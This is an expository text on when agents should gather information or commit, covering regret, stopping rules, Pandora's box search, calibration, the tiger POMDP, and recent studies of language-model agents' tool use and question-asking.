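A plan's worst-case loss is the larger of its losses with and without the fact, and regret is the worst-case loss of the safest plan, the one for which it is smallest. Unlike the value of information, regret uses the worst case instead of an average, so it needs no probabilities. Both measures are zero when one plan is best either way.

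In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records list an 11:40 return deadline for vehicle 1, but today's deadline is 10:00. For an agent that knows only the records, this fact has a regret of 0.353. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a *twin*.

Bad news can also be useless. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best blend stays the same, so learning the price earlier wouldn't have increased the profit.

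Some facts matter only in combination with others. In the ride-planning task, an unwritten rule limits rides to 25 minutes. The regret for this rule is zero for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for an agent that knows every other hidden fact. Between the same two situations, the regret for vehicle 1's return time falls from 0.353 to 0.007. In the previous section's terms, the rule is a complement to the other facts, and the return time is a substitute for them. An agent that valued one question at a time would have no reason to ask about ride length. Tang and colleagues therefore count a fact as relevant if its regret is above zero in either situation.

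Three of the four models Tang and colleagues tested uncovered 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins before their first plan. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost nothing and learned 3% of the relevant facts and none of the twins. The operator sometimes volunteered facts, but the gap between relevant facts and twins was similar when Tang and colleagues counted only what the models had asked about. On 17 larger tasks, the gap disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

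Some of the questions about twins may still have been worthwhile. Asking when vehicle 2 has to be back is reasonable if an answer of 9:00 would have changed the plan, just as the rover's survey was worth doing although an "A" result left its choice unchanged. Even a very good questioner would therefore uncover some twins. But the agent could use its software to find out which vehicles have time to spare, and doing so should produce a much larger gap than 5 to 11 percentage points.

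With complete information, the four models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 5–28% of tasks. When the models had to ask for information, the share rose to 58–98%. They also stopped asking early. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked roughly four questions per task and left most of the relevant facts undiscovered. Only the message limit restricted how many questions the models could ask, so they explored too little, and they chose their questions poorly.

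### Can models tell when they need a tool?

An agent that misjudges its own abilities could also buy the wrong information. A calculator or search engine is useful only when the model would otherwise get the answer wrong. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the tool always provides it, the value of a call equals the probability that the model would fail without it. A model that misjudges this probability will make some unnecessary calls and skip some useful ones.

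Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured separately for each of four small models when it needed a tool. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if any of the ten answers was wrong. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. The models called an unnecessary tool or failed to call a necessary one on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions.

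The models showed no consistent tendency to overuse or underuse tools. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made an unneeded call on 38% of problems and omitted a needed one on under 4%, while Llama-3.2-3B made an unneeded call on 15% and omitted a needed one on 39%. On factual questions, Qwen3-8B omitted needed calls more often than it made unneeded ones. The test is strict, because it counts a tool as needed even when the model is right nine times out of ten without it. When calls use enough of a scarce resource, such a model should answer without the tool.

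Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, looked inside the models for the missing information about when they need a tool. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, which it uses to produce its reply. Sun and colleagues recorded these states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to predict from them whether the model would fail without a tool, using 900 tasks on which they had already seen the model succeed or fail.

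On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six open models tested, which range from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher number to a random task that needs the tool than to a random task that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The models' behaviour was much less selective. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have done without tools. Telling the models that tools were expensive also cut calls on hard tasks, where they needed them. Asking them to reason first about whether they needed a tool generally gave a worse trade between calls and accuracy than the probe did.

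Part of the trouble with the two Llama models was that they failed to call tools correctly. When asked to reason first, they often wrote that they would use a tool but never produced a valid call, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. That drop is little evidence of how well the model judged its needs. The Qwen models allow a fairer comparison, and the probe did better with them too.

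Sun and colleagues turned the probe into a method called Probe and Prefill. If the predicted probability of failure is below a threshold, the software starts the model's reply with a statement that the model can solve the task directly. Otherwise, it starts the reply with a statement that the model needs a tool. The model then completes the reply. If the probe's probabilities are accurate, the threshold sets the minimum value for a tool call, and the agent skips any call below it.

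Averaged over the six models, Probe and Prefill cut tool calls by 38%, or 0.48 per task, and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Telling the models that tools were expensive cut about as many calls, 0.46 per task, but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. In a separate test with web-search questions, Probe and Prefill cut searches by up to 56% with no loss of accuracy.

The probe learned from hundreds of labelled successes and failures that the model never saw, so it may be picking up signs of difficulty that the model cannot use. Its success therefore doesn't show that the models "know" what they need in the ordinary sense. Some evidence on this comes from Cheng and colleagues, who trained one probe to predict whether a model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it. Late in the model's processing, just before it begins its reply, the two probes read almost unrelated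 directions in the hidden states. When the researchers traced individual questions, they found that most of the mismatches arose between the internal sign of need and the action. The sign was weaker for factual questions than for arithmetic, so poor self-knowledge may still explain some of the errors on factual questions.

### Acting on a judgement already made

Hidden states are indirect evidence, but an experimenter can also ask the agent for its judgement and watch what it does next. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions using a search tool and a budget of eight actions. In some runs, the experimenters secretly broke the tool so that it returned paragraphs that belonged to other questions. After each result, they copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful, while the original conversation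 continued undisturbed.

The agents labeled the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time but usually searched again. After labeling five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B stopped to answer on only 1 of 292 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on only 1 of 284. When the experimenters forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it answered 114 correctly.

Persistence can be reasonable if the agent expects the tool to recover, so Zhang and colleagues asked the agents, again on a copy, how likely they were to succeed by continuing and by answering at once. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answering after five useless results succeeded 15–17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time.

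They also checked whether useless results had a cumulative effect. At the same step in the task, an agent that keeps count of useless results should be more likely to answer after an unbroken run of them than if one of the earlier results had been useful. All four open models were slightly less likely to. Finding something useful may give an agent good reason to answer, which could hide the effect. But in a further analysis that allowed for this, each additional useless result still barely changed the small models' chance of answering.

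The original prompt mentioned neither the budget nor any penalty for leaving a question unanswered, so to the agent, another search may have looked free. Zhang and colleagues tried several prompts that supplied what was missing:

- When the prompt stated the budget, the small models did answer, but mostly on their last action. With 16 actions instead of 8, they waited until the sixteenth, used about twice as many calls on a broken tool and did no better.
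- With a price of 0.05 per call, against 1 for a correct answer, the small models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 went the other way and answered almost every question, whatever the evidence.
- Showing the small models a running count of their own useless judgements didn't make them stop on it.
- Stating a rule to answer after five useless results in a row had a partial effect on two of the four open models.

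Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode replaced one error with another. The model answered from memory on 97% of the questions where the tool was broken, but it also gave up before getting a real result on 47% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures.

Taking the decision away from the agent worked. After the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software removed every option except answering. This raised average success by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku, and mostly did no harm in cases where the tool recovered. The same rule did worse when random "useless" signals replaced the agent's judgements, so those judgements contained information that the agent could have used but didn't.

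The evidence that these agents fail to act on their judgements is much stronger than the evidence that they fail to make them. Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception because it was somewhat more likely to stop after a longer failure, but it still used up its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it. The rule raised its success with a broken tool from 0.40 to 0.51.

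This result doesn't apply directly to Sonnet's needless purchases in the partner scenarios, where the model had to calculate in advance whether a test could affect its choice. Here, the model already had the useless result.

### Habit and the wording of the prompt

Habit is harder to test. Developers often train agents on tasks that reward finding the right answer and don't penalize extra searches, which could plausibly teach a model to search whenever it can. Zhang and colleagues tested one such agent, Search-R1, which learned to search through reinforcement learning on question-answering tasks. When its search tool was broken, it used its whole search budget on 45% of questions and answered after only one or two searches on 27%. It was no more likely to answer at a given step after a longer run of failures.

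Search-R1 didn't learn when to stop searching from this training, but that isn't evidence that the training caused its unnecessary searches. Models without the training kept searching in the same way, and Search-R1 ran with its own prompt, so the comparison isn't clean. A proper test would offer the same model the same useless checks before and after training.

Some redundant checks look like habits, because irrelevant features of the prompt can switch them on and off. In a simulated task in *Redundant Checks Before Action* (Yin, 2026), a model has seven keys and five doors to open in order, and each run ends at the first door. The prompt lists which door each key belongs to and whether the key currently works. It also states that an optional inspection would only repeat this information. The model inspected first in 14 of 48 runs. Yin then added a short, unrelated exchange before the task,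 in which the user remarked that penguins are birds and the assistant acknowledged it. Inspections fell to 0 of 48 runs. The model opened the first door in every run, and it used the same key in both runs of each matched pair.

The order of the tools also mattered. In a later version with one door and two working keys, the model inspected first in 9 of 12 runs when the inspection tool was listed first, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was. Neither the penguins nor the tool order could affect the value of inspecting, so the model can't have based these choices on that value.

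In 3 of the 14 needless inspections, the model had already named the right key before it checked, which fits the failure to act that Zhang and colleagues found. In 10 others, it had made no clear statement either way. The effect also seems fragile, since the model never inspected in a version with four doors. Yin tested only one model, DeepSeek Flash, with its reasoning mode off and prompts in Chinese.

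After the runs with the two tool orders, Yin asked the model to explain its first step in four selected cases, twice each. It gave caution as its reason for inspecting and the list of working keys as its reason for opening the door directly. None of the eight answers mentioned the order of the tools, so an agent's own account of why it spent resources on a check may leave out what prompted the check.

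## When to stop looking and commit

Zhang, Wan and colleagues' search agents did better when software made them answer after five useless results in a row. This is a crude *stopping rule*, a rule for when to stop gathering information and commit. The limit is the same regardless of how much of a scarce resource each search uses or how much a wrong answer matters. Statisticians and economists have worked out rules that take both into account, and for some simple problems they have proved that no other rule does better.

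### Wald's sequential test

The first of these rules came from a wartime weapons test. Coleman describes in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* how the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, for example at 1,000, and declared a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. A Navy captain objected that this was wasteful because an experienced officer might see the answer after a few hundred rounds. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, then analysts in a government research group, could not solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

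Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, set out a plan that keeps collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide. It measures the evidence with the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the results are under each of the two hypotheses. For a rover taking independent surveys of sites A and B, the ratio after $n$ results is

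$$\Lambda_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Pr(o_i\mid \text{water at A})}{\Pr(o_i\mid \text{water at B})}.$$

The rover drills at A if the ratio reaches an upper bound, drills at B if it falls to a lower bound, and otherwise takes another survey. With surveys that are 80% reliable, each "A" result multiplies the ratio by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and each "B" result divides it by 4, so the ratio depends only on how many more results favor one site than the other. Suppose the rover starts with a probability of 0.5 for each site and the bounds are 16 and 1/16. It stops when one site is two results ahead. The odds are then 16 to 1, so the rover drills at the wrong site 5.9% of the time.

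A rover that stops as soon as the results agree needs 2.9 surveys on average. One that always takes five surveys and follows the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, so stopping early saves about two surveys per decision at almost the same accuracy. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low as this one's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. But about one run in ten takes six or more surveys, which a rover with power for only five can't complete.

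Wald left the investigator to choose how much risk of each error to accept. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, started from costs instead, with a loss for each wrong choice and a price for sampling. Let $p$ be the probability that the water is at A, $L_A$ the loss from wrongly drilling at A, $L_B$ the loss from wrongly drilling at B, and $c$ the price of a survey. The lowest expected total loss, in the form that Coleman gives, is

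$$J(p)=\min\big\{(1-p)L_A,\;\; p\,L_B,\;\; c+\mathbb{E}[J(p')]\big\}.$$

The three terms are the expected losses from drilling at A, drilling at B and taking another survey, after which the belief becomes $p'$. The solution has two cutoffs: the rover drills at A when its belief is above the upper one, drills at B when it is below the lower one, and keeps surveying in between. If drilling wrongly at A is the worse mistake, the rover needs a higher probability before it drills there.

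For a rover that starts at 0.5 and loses 10 by drilling at the wrong site, the best rule depends on the price of a survey as follows:

| Price of a survey | Stop when one site leads by | Belief on stopping | Chance of error | Average number of surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 3 | 0 (drill at once) | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.73 to 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.23 to 0.73 | 2 | 0.94 | 5.9% | 2.9 |
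| 0.065 to 0.23 | 3 | 0.98 | 1.5% | 4.8 |

The equation also takes later surveys into account when it values the next one. Suppose each survey adds 0.5 to the loss and the first result was "A", so the rover gives site A a probability of 0.8. One more survey by itself would not reduce the expected loss from drilling, so a myopic rover would drill now, with an expected loss of 2. But the term $\mathbb{E}[J(p')]$ includes the surveys that the rover could still take after a "B". If the rover continues until one site leads by two, its expected loss from here is 1.56, including the loss from the surveys.

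### Which box to open first

Wald's rover has only one kind of survey. An agent that can choose among several sources also has to decide which to try first. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes this as a problem facing Pandora, who has several closed boxes. Each contains an unknown reward, but she knows the probabilities of the possible rewards and the price of opening each box. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best reward she has found.

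Weitzman's solution gives each box a *reservation value* $s$. When opening a box takes no time, $s$ solves

$$c=\mathbb{E}[\max(X-s,\,0)],$$

where $X$ is the reward in the box and $c$ is the price of opening it. The right-hand side is the expected improvement for somebody who already holds a reward of $s$, so $s$ is the holding at which the value of looking inside exactly equals the price. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation value next, and stop once she holds a reward above the reservation value of every closed box.

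Suppose one box costs 10 to open and holds either 100 or 0 with equal chance. Its s satisfies 10 = 0.5 × (100 − s), so s = 80. A second box costs 5 and certainly holds 60, so its s is 55. The first box has the higher s, so Pandora should open it first, even though it costs more and its average reward is lower. If she finds 100, she stops. If she finds nothing, she opens the second box for a net 55. Her expected payoff is −10 + 50 + 27.5 = 67.5. If she opens the second box first, it is still worth paying 10 for an even chance of 100, so she always opens both boxes and expects 65.

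The difference is 2.5 because half the time she avoids paying 5 for the second box. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains the order in a similar example by the information gained about later actions. The searcher learns whether to open the other box by opening the risky one, but opening the safe box doesn't change what she should do next.

Weitzman gives the example of a company choosing between two research projects that would make the same product. Project alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves the company either 100 or 55 with equal chance. Project omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone is worth 19.7. The company should still try omega first, because that order has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for trying alpha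 first. The difference is tiny, but most people would expect trying alpha first to be much better.

Outcomes below $s$ don't affect a box's place in the order. If the risky box held 100 or 70 instead of 100 or 0, its average would rise from 50 to 85, but its reservation value would still be 80. Weitzman explains that Pandora can always open a box later, so the only reason to open it now is the chance of finding something good enough to end the search. For boxes that hold a fixed prize $R$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, the formula becomes $s=R-c/p$. An agent looking for a single fault in a program should therefore start with the places that have the highest probability per unit of cost.

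Each reservation value depends on one box alone, so Pandora never has to compare whole plans. This works because the boxes are independent and opening one reveals its contents in full. In the coin bet, the value of seeing one coin depended on seeing the other. Weitzman warns that the rule does not generalize easily, and he lists cases it leaves out, including related boxes, abandoning a project halfway, rewards that disappear if not taken, and a binding time limit.

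### Committing without looking

Pandora also has to open a box before she can keep what is in it, but a language-model agent can usually answer without checking. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies what changes when the searcher may take a box unopened.

In the example above, Pandora no longer has to pay to confirm the sure 60, so she can use it as a fallback. She pays 10 to open the risky box and takes the 60 if that box is empty, which raises her expected payoff to 70.

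For a single box, Doval adds a second cutoff, the *backup value* $x^B$, which solves $c=\mathbb{E}[\max(x^B-X,\,0)]$. It is the fallback at which the searcher is indifferent between opening the box and taking it unopened. The risky box has a backup value of 20, since 0.5 × 20 = 10. If the fallback is worth less than 20, the searcher should take the box unopened, because the option to switch to the fallback if the box is empty is worth less than $c$. If the fallback is worth more than 80, the searcher should ignore the box. The searcher should open the box only if the fallback is worth between 20 and 80, just as Wald's rover surveys only when its belief is between two cutoffs.

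With more boxes, the best order can change too. In Doval's example, a student can pay 0.25 to visit a school before choosing one. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and school B is worth 0 or 3 with equal chance. A student who must visit a school before attending it should visit A first. If the student can enroll without visiting, starting with B is better, with an expected payoff of 2.63 against 2.56, because the student can enroll at A without paying for a visit when B turns out to be worthless. With a third school, the best order of A and B can depend on what the student finds there, in which case no fixed ranking of boxes is optimal. Doval also identifies conditions under which Weitzman's rule still holds.

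### Giving a model the probabilities

Ding and colleagues tested a similar choice between checking and committing. Their method, Calibrate-Then-Act, estimates the agent's *priors*, the probabilities it should start from, and writes them into the prompt. The agent then decides for itself whether to explore. The reward is 1 for a correct result, multiplied by a discount for each exploration action, and 0 for a wrong one.

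The first task is a version of Pandora's problem with three boxes, exactly one of which holds a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box or commit to one, and each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor $\gamma$. The boxes are not independent, because finding one empty makes the others more likely to hold the prize.

The main text of the paper gives the optimal rule as committing when the most likely box has a probability above $\gamma$, and otherwise checking that box. This is not quite right. The correct rule is in the paper's appendix:

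$$V(S)=\max\big\{q,\;\gamma\,[\,q+(1-q)\,V(S\setminus\{i^*\})\,]\big\}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of boxes still in play, $i^*$ is the most likely one, $q$ is its probability, and $V$ is 1 when only one box is left. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the discount is 0.65. Committing is worth 0.6. If the agent checks the first box and finds it empty, two equally likely boxes remain, and checking one of them is worth 0.65. Checking the first box is worth 0.65 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.65) = 0.559, so the agent should commit, even though 0.6 is below the discount.

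The agent should commit when the probability is above $\gamma$, because checking can never be worth more than $\gamma$. Committing can also be right at a lower probability, because the agent may need more than one check, which makes checking worth less. With two equally likely alternatives and a discount of 0.65, the cutoff is about 0.55. Ding and colleagues scored the models against the appendix's rule, so the slip doesn't affect their results.

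They ran 100 such games with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and counted how often it played optimally from start to finish:

| | Priors not stated | Priors stated |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode off | 11% | 20% |
| Reasoning mode on | 23% | 94% |

With both the priors and its reasoning mode, the model earned an average of 0.625, close to the 0.649 of perfect play. The rise from 23% to 94% partly reflects the test's design, since no player can reliably find the optimal move without knowing the priors. The rise from 20% to 94% is more informative, because the model had the priors both times. In one game the priors were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and each check cut the reward to a fifth. Without reasoning, the model checked the least likely box, then the most likely one, and finally guessed the third. With reasoning, it calculated that committing to the second box was worth 0.68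 and checking it only 0.192, so it committed.

#### Questions and files

In the other two tasks, somebody first has to estimate the priors. The second task uses 1,000 questions about obscure facts. The model can answer from memory or retrieve a document first, with a discount between 0.1 and 0.65. It should retrieve when

$$\gamma\,p_{\text{ret}}\ge p_{\text{mem}},$$

where $p_{\text{ret}}$ is its chance of being right after retrieval and $p_{\text{mem}}$ is its chance of being right from memory. Ding and colleagues estimated $p_{\text{ret}}$ as a single average. For $p_{\text{mem}}$, they asked the model how confident it was about each question, then corrected the answer with a curve fitted to its past successes and failures.

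The third task is the data file with an unknown format, where the column separator, quotation mark and number of header lines are all uncertain. A very small language model learned to estimate the probabilities of these details from the filename. Its best guess was right for 67% of the details, about as well as any predictor could do, because the researchers drew the formats at random from probabilities set by the filenames. A program that relied on the best guess for all three details would work on the first try only about 30% of the time.

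The gains were much smaller on the questions than on the boxes. Stating the priors raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293, and with only 1,000 questions, chance could explain part of that difference. Turning on the reasoning mode had made more difference. Without it, the model retrieved a document for 98% of questions at almost any penalty for retrieving, and earned 0.244. Stating the priors mainly made the model retrieve more when the penalty was low and less when it was high.

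On the files, stated priors raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240 without further training. Ding and colleagues then trained two versions of the model by reinforcement learning, using the discounted reward as the score. The model reached 0.259 without stated priors and 0.268 with them. After training without priors, it ran fewer tests, 2.1 per file instead of 2.7, but it still ran at least one on every file before writing any code, even when a test discounted the reward twice as heavily as an attempt at the program. The version with priors sometimes wrote the program first, and did so more often when attempts discounted the reward only slightly.

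The benefit over ordinary training was clear only when an attempt cost no more than a test. When an attempt cost two or four times as much, the two versions performed about equally. A simple fixed plan that used the priors to write the program first was statistically indistinguishable from the trained agent at three of the four cost ratios, and one that always tested first matched it at the fourth, where attempts were most expensive. Somebody who knew the cost ratio could have chosen between the two plans and done about as well, but the trained agent makes that choice by itself.

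### Why calibration decides the outcome

*Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. All of these rules weigh probabilities against losses, so a correct rule applied to badly calibrated probabilities stops at the wrong point. Suppose each survey adds 0.5 to the rover's loss, and the rover thinks its surveys are 95% reliable when they are really 80% reliable. After one result, it believes its chance of error is 5%, which would justify drilling. The real chance is 20%, so its expected total loss is 2.5, compared with 2.06 if it had known the true reliability.

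Qwen3-8B made a far larger error on the fact questions, where its stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by 62 percentage points on average. It answered only 23% correctly from memory, so most of that gap must have been overconfidence. If retrieval leads to a correct answer 58% of the time and the discount is 0.5, retrieving is worth 0.29. A model with a 0.23 chance of answering correctly from memory should therefore retrieve, but it will answer from memory if it estimates that chance at 0.8. The correction curve reduced the average gap to 3 points.

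On its own, the model did not apply the rule to its inflated confidence estimates. If it had, it would hardly ever have retrieved anything. Ding and colleagues found that it mostly answered when it could produce a plausible candidate and retrieved when it couldn't, largely regardless of the penalty for retrieving. This approach is reasonable for a model with unreliable confidence estimates, but it can't adapt when the penalty changes.

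Even a well-calibrated agent needs to identify which questions it is likely to get wrong. A model that gave itself a 23% chance of being right on every question would be perfectly calibrated, but at any given price it would retrieve for every question or for none. With the success rates above, that rule would earn about 0.26. Qwen3-8B earned 0.283 without stated priors, so its retrieval decisions already partly reflected which questions it could answer, and the corrected confidence added only a little.

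Ding and colleagues also tested wrong priors by replacing the filename predictor with worse ones. Scrambling 40% of its predictions lowered the average reward from 0.269 to 0.251, as did treating all options as equally likely. That is below the 0.259 that ordinary training achieved with no stated priors, although they describe even noisy priors as beneficial. When they made the predictor 95% confident in wrong options, the reward fell to 0.203, and the model needed 2.3 attempts at the program instead of 1.5. Unlike an agent that knows it is unsure, a confidently wrong one sees no reason to run a test.

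### Do models know when they have asked enough?

In some tasks, the right time to stop is when the known facts determine the answer, so no probabilities are needed. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-InfoSeek, a collection of 5,251 such problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Most of the problems have a number $k$, the fewest missing facts that would settle the answer in every case. If an animal that can swim must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, $k$ is 3, because telling all four apart takes three facts, such as whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. Sometimes fewer are enough, since gills alone identify the shark.

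The model asks for one fact per turn and decides after each reply whether to answer. Huang and colleagues record whether the facts it collected determine the answer, which they call *final sufficiency*, separately from whether its answer was right. Accuracy alone can miss an early stop, since the model may guess correctly. On MediQ, an older medical test, a 30-billion-parameter model was right 60–70% of the time from the initial, incomplete information alone.

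The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always detected that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. On the logic problems, they classified fewer than 1% of incomplete problems as complete. When two facts were needed, their estimates were too low more than four times as often as too high, and with two or more missing facts they gave the right number less than half the time. In the interactive tests, they often stopped before they had enough information. These tests had no penalty for asking questions, and the cap of ten turns made little difference, so the need to conserve questions can't justify stopping early.

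Miscounting explains only part of the models' difficulty. When Huang and colleagues asked the models to name a smallest sufficient set of facts, no model succeeded on more than 40% of the logic problems with two missing facts, or on more than 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only modestly. The models solved these problems when given all the necessary facts, so reasoning from the facts to the answer was not the obstacle.

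A bad first question did little harm if the model kept asking. For 12 of 14 models, runs where only the second question was useful ended with enough information nearly as often as runs where the first was useful (within 5 percentage points). Models that asked more questions also did better, and the correlation was stronger when more facts were missing. But this correlation is across models, and better models may simply ask more questions, so it doesn't prove that asking more would help a given model.

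In some domains, models sometimes answered incorrectly even when they had enough facts. In the medical problems, where each finding determines which question to ask next, models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually collected every necessary fact. Huang and colleagues gave different models the same finished games of twenty questions and asked each to name the hidden object. Some identified it much more reliably than others. A model that infers too little from its evidence will be poor at judging whether it needs more.

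The habit that Ding and colleagues describe could explain both these early stops and the behavior with the broken search tool, where agents continued long after they had judged the results useless. If an agent stops when a plausible answer comes to mind, it will stop too early on a puzzle where one comes quickly, and too late when a useless tool gives it nothing to build an answer from. This is a conjecture, and it fits the small models better than Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept searching even though it could often answer correctly when forced to.

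Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to train models directly to decide when to stop. In *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*, Liu and Gottron describe a method called CaRT, which automatically labels examples in existing reasoning datasets by whether they contain enough information. A model then learns from these labels when to stop asking questions and give an answer. Liu and Gottron report that CaRT works in simulated medical consultations but do not give figures for the improvement.

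They present the method as teaching a model to compare the future benefit of asking another question with that of stopping. But a label for sufficient information doesn't account for the resources needed to get it. Such labels mark the right place to stop when questions use almost no resources, as in Huang and colleagues' tests. When questions use a lot, an agent should often commit earlier, as the rover does when it spends 0.5 per survey and drills at 94% certainty.

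## Planning several observations ahead

In the equation behind the rover's cutoffs, the expected loss from surveying again already accounted for any later surveys. A POMDP extends this calculation to every kind of action, including actions that change the world, earn a reward and reveal information at the same time.

### Planning over beliefs

An agent may not see the state of the world, but it always knows its own belief. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore treat the belief itself as the state. Each action and observation moves the agent from one belief to another, and choosing when to look becomes part of ordinary planning. Let $V(b)$ be the expected total reward for an agent that has belief $b$ and acts optimally from then on. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*

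$$V(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o \Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big].$$

The first term is the expected immediate reward minus the value of the resources the action uses. The second term averages over the possible observations, where $b_{a,o}$ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action $a$ and observation $o$. The discount $\gamma$ is 1 if later rewards count in full.

This equation has no term that rewards learning, yet an optimal plan still spends resources on information that improves later choices. The reason is easiest to see with complete plans, such as "survey once, then drill where the survey indicates". Any such plan has a fixed expected payoff in each state, so with two states its value is a straight line when plotted against the probability of one of them. An optimal agent uses the best plan for its current belief, so $V$ follows whichever line is highest at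 each point, forming a curve that can bend upward but never downward.

The probability-weighted average of the beliefs an observation can lead to is the current belief. Because the curve bends upward, its average height at those possible beliefs is at least its height at the current one. The difference is the value of the observation for all later decisions. The second term already includes this value, so adding a separate curiosity bonus would count it twice.

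Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the first term seems to reward an agent merely for believing it is in a good state. This does no harm if the agent computes its belief correctly, since the belief then gives the true probabilities.

### The tiger problem

Their best-known example has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Suppose first that the game ends when the agent opens a door.

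Opening a door without listening first is worth (10 − 100) / 2 = −45. After one sound from the left, the tiger is there with probability 0.85, so opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two sounds from the same side, the probability is 0.970 and opening the opposite door is worth 6.7. As with the rover's surveys, the probability depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other.

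Let $e$ be the probability that the tiger is behind the door the agent would choose. Opening that door is worth $10-110e$ on average, and it would be worth 10 if the agent were certain where the tiger was, so further listening can add at most $110e$. Each listen subtracts 1 from the reward, so the agent should open the door once $e$ is below 1/110, or 0.91%. With a lead of three sounds, $e$ is 0.55%, which is below that threshold.

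With a lead of two, $e$ is 3.0% and certainty would add 3.3, so listening might pay. The next sound has a 0.829 chance of extending the lead to three, where opening is worth 9.40. Otherwise the lead falls to one, and the best plan from there is worth 6.16. (This figure comes from solving the Bellman equation for all the leads together, since the agent can move back and forth between them.) Listening is therefore worth

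$$-1+0.829\times 9.40+0.171\times 6.16=7.84,$$

compared with 6.68 for opening. The agent should listen again, although it is already 97% sure.

| Open when one side leads by | Chance of meeting the tiger | Average number of sounds | Expected payoff | Payoff per step if the game repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | 15% | 1 | −7.5 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
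| 3 | 0.55% | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.63 |

In the original version, play continues after the agent opens a door. The tiger moves to a random door, and later rewards are discounted. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best rule in this version is to open a door at a lead of two. The last column of the table helps explain the difference, because in a repeated game each step spent listening also delays the next prize. When they lowered the reliability of the sounds from 85% to 65%, the agent had to wait for a lead of five.

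The best action also depends on how many steps are left. With two steps left in the repeated game, the agent should listen first, even if it is 97% certain where the tiger is. Opening a door immediately would reset the tiger's location and leave only one step, which isn't enough to find it again. If the agent listens first, it can use the last step to open a door with better information.

### How far ahead to look

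Valuing one sound at a time fails here for the same reason it failed for the rover that started at 0.85. After the first sound, a second could confirm the agent's choice of door or leave both doors equally bad, but it could not make the other door the better choice. A myopic agent therefore values the second sound at zero, opens a door after the first and averages −7.5, while the best rule would average 5.2.

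A planner that looks two sounds ahead accounts for the option to listen again instead of guessing if the sounds disagree. This raises its estimate for listening at a lead of one from −7.5 to 2.1, well above the −6.5 for opening. It then waits for a lead of two and averages 4.0. Looking three sounds ahead is enough to find the best rule, as long as the agent plans again after each sound. Such short lookahead is enough in the tiger problem because one kind of observation repeats, but it is enough in few other problems.

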